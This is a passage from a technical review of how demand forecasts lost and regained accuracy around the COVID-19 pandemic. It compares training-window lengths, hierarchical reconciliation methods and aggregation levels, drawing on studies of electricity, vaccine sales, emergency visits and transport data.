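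The researchers then gave the model the actual spending figures, which no forecaster could have had in advance. With these figures, the model reproduced the sharp fall in April but still underestimated the recovery, because people were spending less on experiences and more on goods, which travel by rail. Missing information therefore explains much of the error in the spring, while the later error came from a change in the relationship between spending and rail freight. A different training window could have helped only with the later error.

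Longer-horizon forecasts also lost accuracy. *A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2025) reports errors in total yearly demand of up to 6.12% when the test period includes 2020 and 2021, and up to 4.84% when it excludes them. Both figures are for the worst year, so they give little indication of the error in a typical year.

*Beyond recency and magnitude* (2026) cites a 2024 report by the supply-chain software company E2open, which found that errors in naïve forecasts of consumer goods demand rose significantly during the pandemic. Outdated training data cannot explain this rise, so at least part of the lost accuracy must have come from demand becoming harder to predict. Companies responded by holding larger buffer stocks, which tied up working capital.

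Percentage errors in tourism forecasts meant little while borders were closed. *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* (2026) describes how some forecasters turned to expert judgement. One team made baseline forecasts for 20 countries, then adjusted them under three scenarios based on experts' views of how severely the pandemic had affected each destination.

### Whether accuracy has recovered

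Recent figures from PJM suggest that its forecasts are now about as accurate as before the pandemic. In spring and early summer 2019, its day-ahead errors were between 1.7% and 2.4%. *Forecast vs Actual Fall & Winter 23-24* (Cobb, 2024) reports an hourly MAPE of 1.9% for September 2023 to February 2024, but the model used actual weather, so this figure excludes weather forecast error. For November 2025, RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025) reports an error of 1.17% for hourly peak loads, after continued improvement.

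These figures cover different seasons and use different measures, so they cannot show whether PJM's accuracy has changed by a few tenths of a point since 2019. Large errors still occur for ordinary reasons, such as winter storms. PJM overestimated demand during a storm in late January 2026, with relatively high errors, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* page.

Forecast accuracy recovered less fully for a set of economic series. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares standard methods with large pretrained models that forecast a series without being fitted to it. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, most error measures were about two-thirds below their pandemic peaks but still clearly higher than before the pandemic. Product demand may have behaved differently, and the comparison does not show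 whether the higher errors reflect a lasting change in the economy or a few unusual quarters.

Even where forecasts have recovered, errors from the pandemic can still affect decisions, because companies often use past errors to set safety stock. *Beyond recency and magnitude* argues that old errors are useful only if they represent future uncertainty. Suppose a product's forecast errors had a standard deviation of 30 units during 12 pandemic months and 10 units in the 24 months since. A planner who pools all 36 months gets a standard deviation of about 19 units, and so holds nearly twice the safety stock that current errors justify.

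### A distributor whose forecasts improved

Some companies may have lost no accuracy. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (Žunić, Korjenić and colleagues, 2021) examines monthly sales forecasts for one of the largest distributors in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The forecasts covered the distributor's 50 most important products in four parts of the business and used up to seven years of data. Prophet fits a trend, a seasonal pattern and holiday effects to each product separately, while DeepAR+ and CNN-QR are neural networks that learn from all the products together.

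Žunić and colleagues forecast sales for the next month and the next quarter, using rolling origins with an expanding window. Their forecasts covered the 12 months before the pandemic reached the country and the first 12 months after. They measured accuracy by the weighted average percentage error (WAPE), which divides the total absolute error by total sales. For the most popular products, the errors changed little and were slightly smaller in the pandemic year. Žunić and colleagues attribute this mostly to the longer history.

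Because the window expanded, each origin in the pandemic year had 12 more months of data than the matching origin a year earlier. For a model that estimates a separate mean for each calendar month, going from five years of stable data to six lowers the MSFE from 1.200 to 1.167 times the noise variance, which reduces the typical error by about 1.4%. So if demand had not changed, one more year of data could have improved accuracy only slightly.

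Several other things could have produced an improvement of that size. If sales rose by 5% and the errors in units stayed the same, the WAPE would fall by nearly 5%. Demand for these products may also have been steadier that year. Monthly totals hide short disruptions, since a rush in one week and a lull in the next can cancel out. Because the forecast origin moved forward every month, only the first of the 12 one-month forecasts was made before the pandemic, and the rest could use pandemic sales data.

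Žunić and colleagues published their sales data, so other researchers could test the explanation by repeating the pandemic-year forecasts without the oldest 12 months of data and checking whether the improvement disappears. Whatever the explanation, their result is good evidence that a break in the wider economy need not damage every company's forecasts.

The Portuguese researchers also added a year of history and moved to a new test year, but their errors rose, as in the GSK vaccine comparison. Before-and-after comparisons like these can show how much accuracy changed and when, as the monthly figures for the American markets do, but not whether the length of the training window caused the change or whether another window would have prevented it.

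## Accuracy in totals and in single products

A company's total sales are usually easier to forecast than the sales of any one product, because unrelated ups and downs partly cancel in the total. When a break moves many products in the same direction, the changes do not cancel, so the total can lose most of that advantage.

### Shared and separate shifts

Suppose a company sells 16 products. Each averages 100 units a month with a standard deviation of 20, and their monthly fluctuations are independent. A planner who forecasts 100 for a product has a typical (root mean squared) error of 20 units, or 20%. Total sales average 1,600 units, but their standard deviation is only 20 × √16 = 80 units, or 5%.

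Now suppose demand for every product drops by 20% and the planner's forecasts stay the same. The typical error for a product combines 20 units of noise with 20 units of bias, giving √(20² + 20²), or about 28 units. For the total, it is √(80² + 320²), or about 330 units, which is 21% of 1,600. The error for a product grows by about 40%, while the error for the total quadruples.

If demand for each product instead moves up or down by 20 units independently, each product's error is again 28%. The rises and falls mostly cancel in the total, typically leaving a shift of about 80 units, so the total's error rises only to 7%.

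Real shifts are often partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between the shifts in any two products, s the typical size of a shift and σ the noise, both as percentages of normal sales. For n equal products, the squared percentage error of the total is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

With 16 products and shifts of 20%, the error in the total is about 9% if the correlation between shifts is 0.1 and about 15% if it is 0.5. Adding more products reduces every term in this formula except s²ρ, so even a weak correlation limits how accurate the total can be.

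Errors also cancel less when a few products dominate sales. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) found that 11% to 21% of the items made up 80% of unit sales in six grocery categories of the Dominick's supermarket chain. If three of the 16 products accounted for 80% of sales, the noise in the total would be about 9% instead of 5%. If sales of one of those three then halved, the total would fall by 13%, and a planner who looked only at the total could mistake this for a drop across products.

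Comparing errors at different levels therefore gives a hint about whether a shock was shared, which affects how to respond. After the shared 20% drop, each product keeps its old share of sales, so a planner who corrects the total to 1,280 and splits it by the old shares correctly gets 80 for each product. After separate shifts, the total looks almost normal but the old shares are wrong. For example, Australians' trips abroad shifted from the United States to Japan, so an airline that split the total by its old shares would have too many seats to the United States and too few to Japan.

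### Scaled errors and the best window at each level

The choice of error measure changes how accuracy in totals compares with accuracy in single products. RMSSE scales errors by the one-month change in sales, which is a much smaller percentage of sales for a total than for a single product. The table shows both measures for the 16 products.

| | Product, % error | Total, % error | Product, RMSSE | Total, RMSSE |
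|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 20 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Separate shifts of 20% | 28 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared drop of 20% | 28 | 21 | 1.00 | 2.92 |

In this example, the total has no better RMSSE than the single products, even before the break. When demand for each product shifts separately, RMSSE rises equally at both levels. When demand drops across all products together, the total's RMSSE becomes far worse than the products'.

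In real data, totals can have lower scaled errors than their parts when their patterns are clearer. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting in Emergency Medical Services* (Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman, 2024) forecasts daily ambulance call-outs in part of Great Britain, using data from October 2015 to July 2019. It scores forecasts for 43 to 84 days ahead from ten forecast origins. A combination of four methods had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 0.60 for the total, 0.73 for three control areas, 0.77 for seven health boards, and 0.99 for the 691 most detailed series. The higher-level series had stronger trends and weekly patterns, while the detailed ones were mostly noise.

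The total lost this advantage when the method ignored those patterns. Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman's simplest benchmark, which assumes that future days will be like past ones, had a MASE of 1.17 for the total and 1.03 for the detailed series. These data predate the pandemic, but a shared break has the same effect. When a forecast misses something that many series have in common, the error relative to normal variation is largest in the total.

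The total and the single products may also need different training windows. If demand for all 16 products falls by 5%, the shift size d is 0.25 for each product, where the noise is 20%, and 1 for the total, where the noise is 5%. In the earlier table, with 12 months of post-break data, adding 96 old months slightly improves a forecast when d is 0.25 but makes it much worse when d is 1. The planner should therefore keep the long history for the products and drop it for the total, but the product forecasts will then no longer add up to the total forecast.

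### GSK's vaccine sales

Angam and colleagues measured how accurately GSK's monthly vaccine sales could be forecast before and during the pandemic. The sales data, which run from 2010 to 2021, form a hierarchy with five levels. The researchers used only the top three so that even the most detailed series had enough data. These levels contain three commercial segments, ten product families, and 16 aggregated products, each combining several versions of a vaccine. Some series start after 2010 because the vaccines were new.

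Some year-end corrections in the sales records made monthly sales negative. Angam and colleagues replaced the negative values and adjusted the other months to keep the yearly totals the same. They also smoothed extreme values. If they did this for 2020 and 2021 too, the results understate how much the pandemic disrupted sales.

They then fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to each of the 29 series. ARIMA models predict a series from its own recent values and recent forecast errors, and the seasonal version also uses values and errors from the same point in earlier cycles. The models for 2020–21 had two more years of training data than those for 2018–19.

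The table shows simple averages of the published results for each level. The net error is the absolute difference between total forecast and actual sales over six months, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Level | RMSSE, 2018–19 | RMSSE, 2020–21 | Series with a higher RMSSE | Net error, 2018–19 | Net error, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segments | 0.79 | 1.08 | 2 of 3 | 10% | 15% |
| Families | 1.53 | 1.89 | 8 of 10 | 18% | 20% |
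| Products | 1.47 | 2.04 | 13 of 16 | 19% | 24% |

The segments were the easiest to forecast in both periods. RMSSE rose for 23 of the 29 series, but the changes varied widely. For one product, it quadrupled from 0.47 to 1.88, while for another it fell from 3.21 to 3.00.

In the net error, an over-forecast in one month can offset an under-forecast in another, so erratic monthly sales would affect it less than they would affect RMSSE. The net error still rose for 20 of the 29 series, so at least part of the problem was that the forecasts were too high or too low for months at a time.

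The evidence is too weak to settle whether the products shared the shock, because there are only three segments and one of them had a lower RMSSE in the pandemic. Average RMSSE rose by 36% for segments and 39% for products. With about five products in each segment, a fully shared shift should have raised the segments' RMSSE much more than the products', so the similar increases suggest mostly separate shifts. But the net error rose by about half for segments and only a quarter for products, which suggests that the shifts had something in common.

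### What the larger training set can explain

Angam and colleagues write that accuracy fell "despite the use of a larger training set" and reasonably conclude that the behaviour of vaccine sales had changed. The study did not test whether longer training windows had failed, though a reader could take the phrase to mean that they had.

The test years changed along with the length of the training window. Forecasting the pandemic years with a model trained only on the eight years from 2012 to 2019 would have separated the two effects.

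The 24 added months of training history would probably have made little difference to the score, since they all came from before the break. The average RMSSE rose by 24% to 39%, a much larger change than the small gain in accuracy that the theory predicts from two extra years.

Angam and colleagues used rolling origins only within the training data, to choose each model's seasonal cycle. To measure the lost accuracy, they forecast two years from a single origin, so none of the final models was trained on pandemic sales.

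The statistical test also overstates the evidence. It compares errors before and during the pandemic for all 29 series under seven sets of forecasts, and the resulting 203 pairs give a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the pairs are far from independent, because each family's sales are the sum of its products' sales and all seven sets start from the same ARIMA forecasts.

A simpler check uses only the original forecasts for the 16 products, which became less accurate for 13 of them. If each product's forecasts were equally likely to improve or get worse, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This check still assumes that the products are independent, even though the same pandemic affected them all. The evidence that accuracy fell is still good, but much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

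### Making the forecasts add up

When a planner forecasts each product and the total separately, the product forecasts rarely add up to the total forecast. A bottom-up approach forecasts only the products and sums the results, while a top-down approach forecasts the total and splits it by historical shares. Reconciliation starts with a separate forecast for every series, called a base forecast, and adjusts these forecasts so that they add up.

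Most reconciliation methods use the formula

$$\tilde{y} = S\,(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\,\hat{y}$$

where ŷ holds the base forecasts, ỹ holds the adjusted ones, and the matrix S records which products belong to which totals. The matrix W describes how large an error to expect in each base forecast, so that the less reliable forecasts change more. The methods differ mainly in how they fill in W:

- **Ordinary least squares** expects errors of equal size in every series.
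- **Variance scaling** uses the variance of each series' past errors.
- **Structural scaling** assumes that the error variance of a total is proportional to the number of products in it.
- **Minimum trace (MinT)** uses the variances of the past errors and also the covariances between series.

The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes reconciliation as effectively a form of forecast combination, which is one of the main reasons it can improve accuracy. For example, the reconciled forecast for a segment combines its own base forecast with those for its products.

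Reconciliation cannot correct an error that all levels share. After the shared 20% drop, the old forecasts of 100 for each product and 1,600 for the total still add up, so the formula leaves them unchanged and they all remain too high. According to *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026), MinT assumes that base forecasts are unbiased given all the information available at the origin. The paper calls this a very strong requirement that rarely holds even in ordinary times, because forecasters usually base each forecast only on that series' own history.

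If the forecasts at one level adapt to a break before the others, reconciliation can pass some of the correction to the other levels. Suppose the planner has lowered the total to 1,280 but still forecasts 100 for each product. Structural scaling gives 90 for each product and 1,440 for the total, which is halfway between 1,280 and the 1,600 that the product forecasts add up to. Ordinary least squares gives about 81 and 1,299, because it does not account for the fact that a total normally has a larger error in units than a product. This works well here because the forecast for the total was right.

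Errors spread in the same way. Suppose demand has not changed and all the forecasts are right except one, which is 300 for a product that will sell 100. Structural scaling lowers that forecast only to 294. It also raises the correct forecast for the total from 1,600 to 1,700 and lowers the correct forecast for each of the other 15 products from 100 to 94. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026) identifies this weakness in MinT, which penalises squared adjustments and so lets a few bad forecasts distort the good ones.

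### Reconciled vaccine forecasts

Angam and colleagues found that MinT and structural scaling had the lowest errors of the methods they compared, both before and during the pandemic, and concluded that these two were more robust to changes in demand. The averages for the 16 products support this for structural scaling but not for MinT.

| Method | RMSSE, 2018–19 | RMSSE, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reconciliation | 1.47 | 2.04 |
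| Ordinary least squares | 1.27 | 1.92 |
| Variance scaling | 1.07 | 1.59 |
| Structural scaling | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| MinT | 0.68 | 1.25 |

MinT's error stayed well below that of the unreconciled forecasts but rose by the same amount, about 0.57. Errors also rose for segments, from 0.47 to 0.77 with MinT and from 0.51 to 0.61 with structural scaling. For families, MinT's error rose from 0.57 to 0.85, while that of structural scaling fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75.

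One possible reason is that MinT learns its weights from past errors. For 29 series, it has to estimate 435 variances and covariances, here from at most ten years of pre-pandemic monthly data. In *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2025) warn that such estimates can be wrong if the underlying trends shift. They propose choosing the adjustment that performs best in the worst case across a range of possible weights, and report more accurate forecasts than existing methods on five real data sets. Structural scaling avoids the problem because its weights depend only on the shape of the hierarchy.

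That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary least squares doesn't use past errors either, and its RMSSE rose by about half. The published figures also contain an unexplained pattern. For 14 of the 16 products, MinT's RMSSE for 2018–19 equals the unreconciled RMSSE minus an exact multiple of 0.1 (0.8226 compared with 1.7226 unreconciled, for example). Reconciliation would not normally produce such round differences. The gains are also very large, with structural scaling cutting the products' average RMSSE during the pandemic by 60%. Until other researchers repeat the comparison, the ranking of the methods is only weak evidence about which one to use after a break.

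Gains in the ambulance data were much smaller. MinT lowered the MASE of the combined forecast from 0.60 to 0.56 for the total and from 0.73 to 0.71 for the control areas, but raised it from 0.99 to 1.56 for the most detailed series. Rostami-Tabar and Hyndman suggest noise in those series may be the reason. An ambulance service that uses the detailed forecasts to dispatch vehicles could therefore lose accuracy by making them add up to the total, even without a break.

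### French electricity in the first lockdown

A largely shared shock can make forecasts of a total less accurate, as it did for electricity demand in France. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) covers half-hourly demand in the country and 12 of its regions. The study fitted a model to national demand from 2012 to August 2019, with temperature, the calendar, and demand a day and a week earlier as inputs. The model's MAPE was 1.36% from September 2019 to mid-March 2020. It rose to 4.82% during the lockdown, when national demand fell by about 10%, and was 1.84% from mid-May to mid-September. These figures exclude errors in weather forecasts because the model used actual temperatures.

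Separate regional models had much larger errors on average than the national model, because demand fluctuates more in a smaller area, but they helped forecast the national total. The researchers trained additional models each day on the latest pandemic data to correct the old model's errors. Correcting with national data reduced the lockdown error to 2.41%. Combining several corrected forecasts for each region, weighted by recent accuracy, and adding up the results reduced it to 2.08%. Some of that difference may come from combining several forecasts rather than from the regional detail.

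The researchers also tried using the same weights for every region and for the country, which would be sensible if the shock were the same everywhere. During the lockdown, this version had the highest error of those that adapted, at 2.56%. Afterward it had the lowest, at 0.91%, compared with 1.02% for the sum of the regional forecasts. Demand fell throughout the country, but the researchers suspect that the lockdown affected the regions at different times, which would make a common correction less accurate during that period.

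### From weeks to months

Adding up weeks has much the same effect as adding up products. Ordinary weekly fluctuations partly cancel in a monthly total, but a lasting shift remains because it affects every week. If weekly noise is independent, a shift of d standard deviations in weekly sales becomes a shift of d√m standard deviations in totals of m weeks. For example, a shift of half a standard deviation in weekly sales becomes a full standard deviation in four-week totals.

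Grouping weeks into four-week totals makes the shift easier to see on a chart but no easier to estimate, because it leaves a quarter as many observations. Twelve weeks after the break, the planner has 12 weekly figures or three four-week totals. Either way, assuming the old mean is known, the estimated shift is about 1.7 times its standard error. Grouping also doesn't change which training window is better. In the formula for an average, it multiplies d² by four and divides the numbers of old and new observations by four, so the longer window helps in the same cases.

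Longer time periods also delay evidence of a break. Suppose demand drops after the first week of a four-week period. That period's total includes only three weeks at the new level, so it shows three-quarters of the drop. The first total made up entirely of post-break weeks is available only seven weeks after the break, when a planner with weekly data would already have seven observations at the new level.

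Overlapping totals reduce this delay. Each week, the planner adds up the latest four weeks of sales, so the first total without pre-break data is available four weeks after the break. *To aggregate or not to aggregate* (Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos, 2021) points out that overlapping periods also preserve far more observations. Two years of weekly sales give 26 separate four-week totals but 101 overlapping ones. But neighbouring totals share three of their four weeks, so the 101 totals contain much less information than 101 independent observations would.

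Rostami-Tabar and colleagues used formulas and real monthly series to compare forecasts made from the original data with forecasts made from totals over overlapping and separate periods. The best choice depended on the length of the history, the forecast horizon and how strongly demand depends on its own past. In earlier work, Rostami-Tabar and co-authors found that the original data give better forecasts than separate totals when successive values are strongly and positively related. Their formulas assume a constant mean, but the original data probably also have an advantage soon after a level shift, when recent values are again a much better guide than old ones.

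Forecasters can also reconcile weekly forecasts with monthly ones, although this has the same problem with estimated weights. *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024) tested this on attendances at accident and emergency departments from 2010 to 2015, with 52 months of data. Every method that used estimated error covariances made the weekly forecasts less accurate on the test data.

Monthly totals can also hide short disruptions, as noted for the Bosnian distributor. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs of pasta a week, with a standard deviation of 20. Customers stock up and buy 160 one week, then 40 the next. A forecast of 100 misses by three standard deviations in both weeks, but if the two weeks fall in the same month, the monthly total is normal. A study of monthly sales could report no loss of accuracy even though the shop had empty shelves one week and too much stock the next.

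Changes in timing can also disappear in totals. The French lockdown altered the daily and weekly patterns of electricity use as well as its level. If people use less power at eight in the morning and more at noon, the daily total may not change. A power company deciding how much generation to run each half-hour would still have the wrong forecast, and it has to measure accuracy by the half-hour to detect the error.

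## Direct tests of longer and shorter training windows

A direct test of window length, unlike the before-and-after comparisons, keeps the model and the forecast dates the same and changes only the amount of history used to fit the model. A few studies have run this test on real demand data, some with test dates after March 2020.

### Four American emergency departments

Napoli and colleagues forecast monthly visits to three adult emergency departments and one pediatric department, which together had about 250,000 visits a year. They used the Holt-Winters method, which adds a trend and a seasonal pattern to exponential smoothing, first with 12 months of past data and then with 24. The table gives the MAPE for March 2018 to January 2020 ("before"), February 2020 to February 2022 ("during") and March 2022 to April 2023 ("after").

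| Department | Before, 12 months | Before, 24 months | During, 12 months | During, 24 months | After, 12 months | After, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 1 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 7.40 | 7.09 | 3.85 | 3.14 |
| Adult 2 | 2.21 | 2.36 | 9.84 | 10.61 | 4.12 | 4.09 |
| Adult 3 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 9.51 | 9.08 | 4.37 | 4.72 |
| Average of all four | 3.18 | 3.37 | 11.31 | 11.51 | 6.16 | 5.91 |

On average, the choice of window changed the error by at most a quarter of a percentage point, while the start of the pandemic raised it by about eight points. During the pandemic, the longer window did better in two of the three adult departments and worse in the third.

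Napoli and colleagues publish confidence intervals no more than about 0.2 percentage points wide for the Holt-Winters errors in each adult department, which is far too narrow for averages of 14 to 25 monthly errors. With 14 errors averaging about 4%, ordinary scatter would give a margin of roughly 1.5 points either way. The difference between two training windows is less uncertain because both were tested on the same months, but a gap of 0.25 points could easily be chance.

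The choice of method mattered much more. With 24 months of data, Excel's built-in seasonal smoothing had the lowest average error of the four methods in the adult departments before the pandemic (2.18%) and the highest during it (16.69%). Holt-Winters, also with 24 months of data, had an average error of 8.93% during the pandemic.

Window length mattered so little partly because Holt-Winters already discounts old data. The older half of a 24-month window has only 1.4% of the total weight in the estimated level when the decay rate γ is 0.7, and 22% when γ is 0.9. The longer window may matter more for the seasonal pattern, since 12 months of data include only one January.

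The contents of the windows also limit what the comparison can show. If each forecast used the months just before it, then for March 2022 the shorter window reached back to March 2021 and the longer one to March 2020, so both held only pandemic months. The results for the final period therefore measure the effect of adding older pandemic data. Including a full pre-pandemic year would have required a window of at least three years.

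The Balearic study of emergency visits avoided such a window. Before the pandemic, the researchers had trained a seasonal ARIMA model on the year preceding the test period, but they left it out of their 2022 test because the preceding year fell in the pandemic. The hotel example had the same problem, since most of the recent months in its training window were abnormal.

The pre-pandemic results are harder to explain, because the shorter window did slightly better in all three adult departments. In stable conditions, a second year of data should help a seasonal model, cutting the typical error by about 13% if the model estimates a separate mean for each calendar month. Visits may have been changing gradually, which would have made the older year less useful. Some of the errors may also measure how well the model fitted the data rather than how well it forecast, because the study's data begin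 in March 2018, the first month it scores, so there were no earlier months from which to forecast it.

### Bringing back the pre-pandemic years

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model*, ran a test closer to the planner's question. They forecast hourly bike hire and yellow-taxi trips in different parts of New York City. Each test forecast was for one hour ahead in July 2023 and used the previous six hours of trips. They trained five types of neural network on the latest 12, 24, 48 and 96 months of data.

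The 24-month window starts in mid-2021. The 48-month window adds the first lockdown and about eight months before it, and the 96-month window adds four more years, all before the pandemic. The table gives the mean absolute error in trips, averaged over the five networks.

| Training window | Starts in | Bikes | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | mid-2022 | 6.51 | 7.35 |
| 24 months | mid-2021 | 6.38 | 7.34 |
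| 48 months | mid-2019 | 6.31 | 7.34 |
| 96 months | mid-2015 | 6.33 | 7.41 |

For bikes, extending the window from 12 to 48 months reduced the error by about 3%, and adding the four oldest years then raised it by 0.3%. For taxis, the three shorter windows performed almost equally well, but adding the oldest years raised the error by 1%. Four of the five networks performed worst with the 96-month window. Huang and colleagues suggest that the old travel patterns no longer matched current ones.

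All these effects are small, even though travel in New York changed enormously in 2020, probably in part because the networks use the last six hours of trips as input. If trips in an area halve, that input halves too, and its relationship to the next hour's trips may stay much the same. The break would then have little effect on the model's accuracy, although it would badly affect a forecast based on the average of past years. Including the lockdown months in the training data did no visible harm either.

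The networks also had plenty of recent data. The bike data has 8,760 hourly observations a year for each of its 114 areas, so estimation error was probably modest even with the shortest window. A company with monthly sales data has only 12 observations a year per product, so older data could help or harm its forecasts much more.

The test covers a single month in one city. Neural networks also start training from random values, so two runs on the same data can give slightly different errors, which could explain the difference of 0.02 between the two longest windows for bikes.

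### Electricity demand after the first lockdown

In another study of pandemic demand, the usefulness of old data depended on which days it came from. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) trained three neural networks only on pre-lockdown weekends, then used them to make day-ahead demand forecasts for ten weeks under a stay-at-home order. The networks' MAPEs were 3.85%, 4.04% and 4.13%, compared with 5.32% for the study's benchmark.

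Dropping the weekdays removes about five-sevenths of the training data, but the remaining weekend days resemble lockdown days more closely. Changing the window length could not have isolated these days, since every window of several weeks contains both weekdays and weekends. Grid operators also relied on this resemblance when they adjusted their forecasts by hand.

By early 2021, forecasters could combine old and new data. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (Ziel, 2021) describes an entry that came third in a competition to forecast a city's hourly electricity demand over 30 days. The city's demand had dropped in March 2020 and then partly recovered. Ziel fitted several types of model to eight training windows of 28 to 1,123 days, and used accuracy over the latest 60 days to choose which forecasts to combine.

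For the forecast of 1 February 2021, the procedure chose five models. Two were trained on about three years of data, most of it from before the pandemic, another on about three months, and a fourth on about seven months. In the 60-day selection period, the combination's error was about 10% lower than that of the best single model. Ziel does not report errors by window length, so we can't separate the gain from mixing windows from the gain from mixing types of model. The result still suggests that two years of pre-pandemic data were useful ten months after the break. Ziel expected long windows to help with rare events such as annual effects, and short ones to adapt faster.

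The models with shorter windows had more weight in forecasts 40 hours ahead than in those 17 hours ahead. This fits the theory that old data distort autoregressive forecasts less at short horizons.

Share returns showed a different pattern. In *Which Past Matters?*, Chalvatzis (2026) trained a neural network on 6, 12 or 24 months of American data and predicted how shares would rank by return over the next 5 to 120 minutes. For the shortest horizons, the best version used six months of data and favoured recent months. For 60 and 120 minutes, the best versions drew months evenly from the available history. Versions with more training data could also draw on older months, so the effects of quantity and age can't be separated. Returns lack the stable level and seasonal peaks of most product demand, so there is little reason to expect the same horizons to favour the same windows in demand forecasting.

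### Electricity prices and the time since a break

Many more direct tests come from forecasts of electricity prices rather than demand. In *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023) forecast five-minute prices in South Australia from 2018 to 2021. They retrained a type of random forest every day on the latest month, three months or year of data.

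Over the four years, the average absolute error of the central forecast was about A$43.1 per megawatt-hour with one month of data, A$42.1 with three months and A$42.4 with a year. The one-month model was worse than the one-year model at every point of the price distribution that Cornell and colleagues tested. But around the start of 2020, it began to beat the one-year model consistently. Later that year, the one-year model was slightly ahead again.

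The formula for an average gives a similar timescale. If prices shift by one standard deviation and daily noise is independent, then thirty days later a 30-day average has an MSFE of 1.033 times the noise variance, while a 365-day average has one of about 1.845. The 365-day average becomes more accurate only when it contains fewer than about 64 days from before the shift, which takes roughly ten months. With a shift of half a standard deviation, it takes about eight months. Real prices are more complicated because each day's price depends on the previous day's, but the formula shows why a short window can be much more accurate for most of a year and still be less accurate over four years.

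Cornell and colleagues attribute the change in 2020 to the pandemic. The median price in South Australia halved, from A$83.50 in 2019 to A$41.75 in 2020, and other changes in the market may have contributed. A short training window would have helped whatever the cause.

### Simple and complex models

The best window also depends on how many parameters a model has to estimate. Fezzi and Mosetti (2020), in *Size Matters*, tested this on electricity prices in the Nordic countries and Italy from 2014 to 2016. They used a separate model for each hour of the day, so a six-day window gives each model only six observations. The table compares each model's error with a 300-day window, similar to those in common use, to its error with its best window. Errors are mean absolute errors in euros for the Nordic price in one morning peak hour of 2015.

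| Model | Parameters | Error with 300 days | Best window | Error with best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on forecast demand | 2 | 6.03 | 6 days | 3.21 |
| The same, with past prices | 3 | 4.21 | 23 days | 3.32 |
| Regression with several past prices and weekday effects | 9 | 3.38 | 95 days | 3.25 |
| Larger version of that regression | 14 | 2.87 | all data | 2.79 |
| Neural network | 64 | 3.60 | all data | 3.43 |

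The simplest model was the worst with 300 days of data but beat the neural network with six days. Its information about recent prices comes only from the training window, so the window has to be short for the model to follow the current price level. Six observations for two parameters is also about the minimum that Pesaran and Timmermann suggest. The larger regression includes recent prices as inputs, so it can follow the price level even with a long window, which it needs to estimate its 14 parameters.

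Fezzi and Mosetti then used the windows chosen on 2015 data to forecast 2016, which is a fairer test. In 39 of the 48 combinations of market and hour, the best model with a chosen window beat the best model with a 300-day window. In the Nordic market, the two-parameter regression was the most accurate in 13 of the 24 hours, which were the busy daytime hours when prices were unstable. Larger models with long windows did best in the calmer hours.

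The window that worked best in 2015 was not always the best choice for 2016. At three of the quietest hours, the larger regression did better in 2016 with the standard 300 days. A planner who tests many windows on one year of sales could likewise pick one that happened to suit that year.

Motamedi and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they compared two-year and eight-year windows for platelet demand. Average use was about 18 units a day. The table gives the mean absolute error in units for models refitted every week.

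| Model | Two years | Eight years |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 6.43 | 5.56 |
| Prophet | 5.95 | 4.61 |
| Regression with clinical data | 5.15 | 5.16 |
| Random forest with clinical data | 5.17 | 5.01 |
| Neural network with clinical data | 4.97 | 4.87 |

The two models that used only past demand improved by 14% and 23% with the longer history. The errors of the three models with clinical data changed by 3% or less, which suggests that current clinical information can partly replace a long record. For Prophet, the gain also depended on how often the researchers refitted the model. With daily refits, its error was 4.20 units with two years of data and 4.28 with eight.

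Some of the published figures must be wrong. In several rows, including the neural network's, the mean absolute error is larger than the root mean squared error, which is impossible for the same set of forecasts. The overall result is still plausible because demand was fairly stable. Motamedi and colleagues found that its seasonal pattern had not changed much over the eight years, so the older data added little bias.

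The effect of more training history can differ between retailers even in ordinary times. Using sales data from before the pandemic, Iyer and Dabbeeru tested a neural network that keeps a running description of each product and updates it with planned prices and promotions. More history made the network more accurate for Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, but less accurate for Walmart.

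The best model also depended on how much sales history each product had. For products with less than 26 weeks of sales, the neural network was clearly more accurate than a tree-based model on six of nine data sets. For products with long records, the tree-based model was clearly more accurate on six of the nine. A company may therefore need different models, as well as different training windows, for new and established products.

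### How much history to give a pretrained model

A planner can use a pretrained forecasting model without fitting it to the company's sales, because the developer has already trained it on many other series. The planner supplies recent sales as input and chooses how much history to include. A long input has much the same drawback as a long training window, since it may include data from before a break.

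An earlier paper, *Sales Forecast in E-commerce using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017), varied the input length of a network trained on online sales. It reported that a short input held too little information, while a long one could worsen the forecasts by adding irrelevant data.

*Conflicting History in Foundation Model Return Forecasts* (Bulut, 2026) tested five pretrained models on financial returns, the percentage changes in asset prices. It began with matched pairs of simulated return histories. In one history of each pair, the same relationship held throughout, such as a rise tending to follow a rise. In the other, the returns followed the opposite relationship until 16, 64 or 128 returns before the forecast origin. Both histories in a pair had the same recent returns and the same true distribution for the next return, so any difference in expected error came from the older data.

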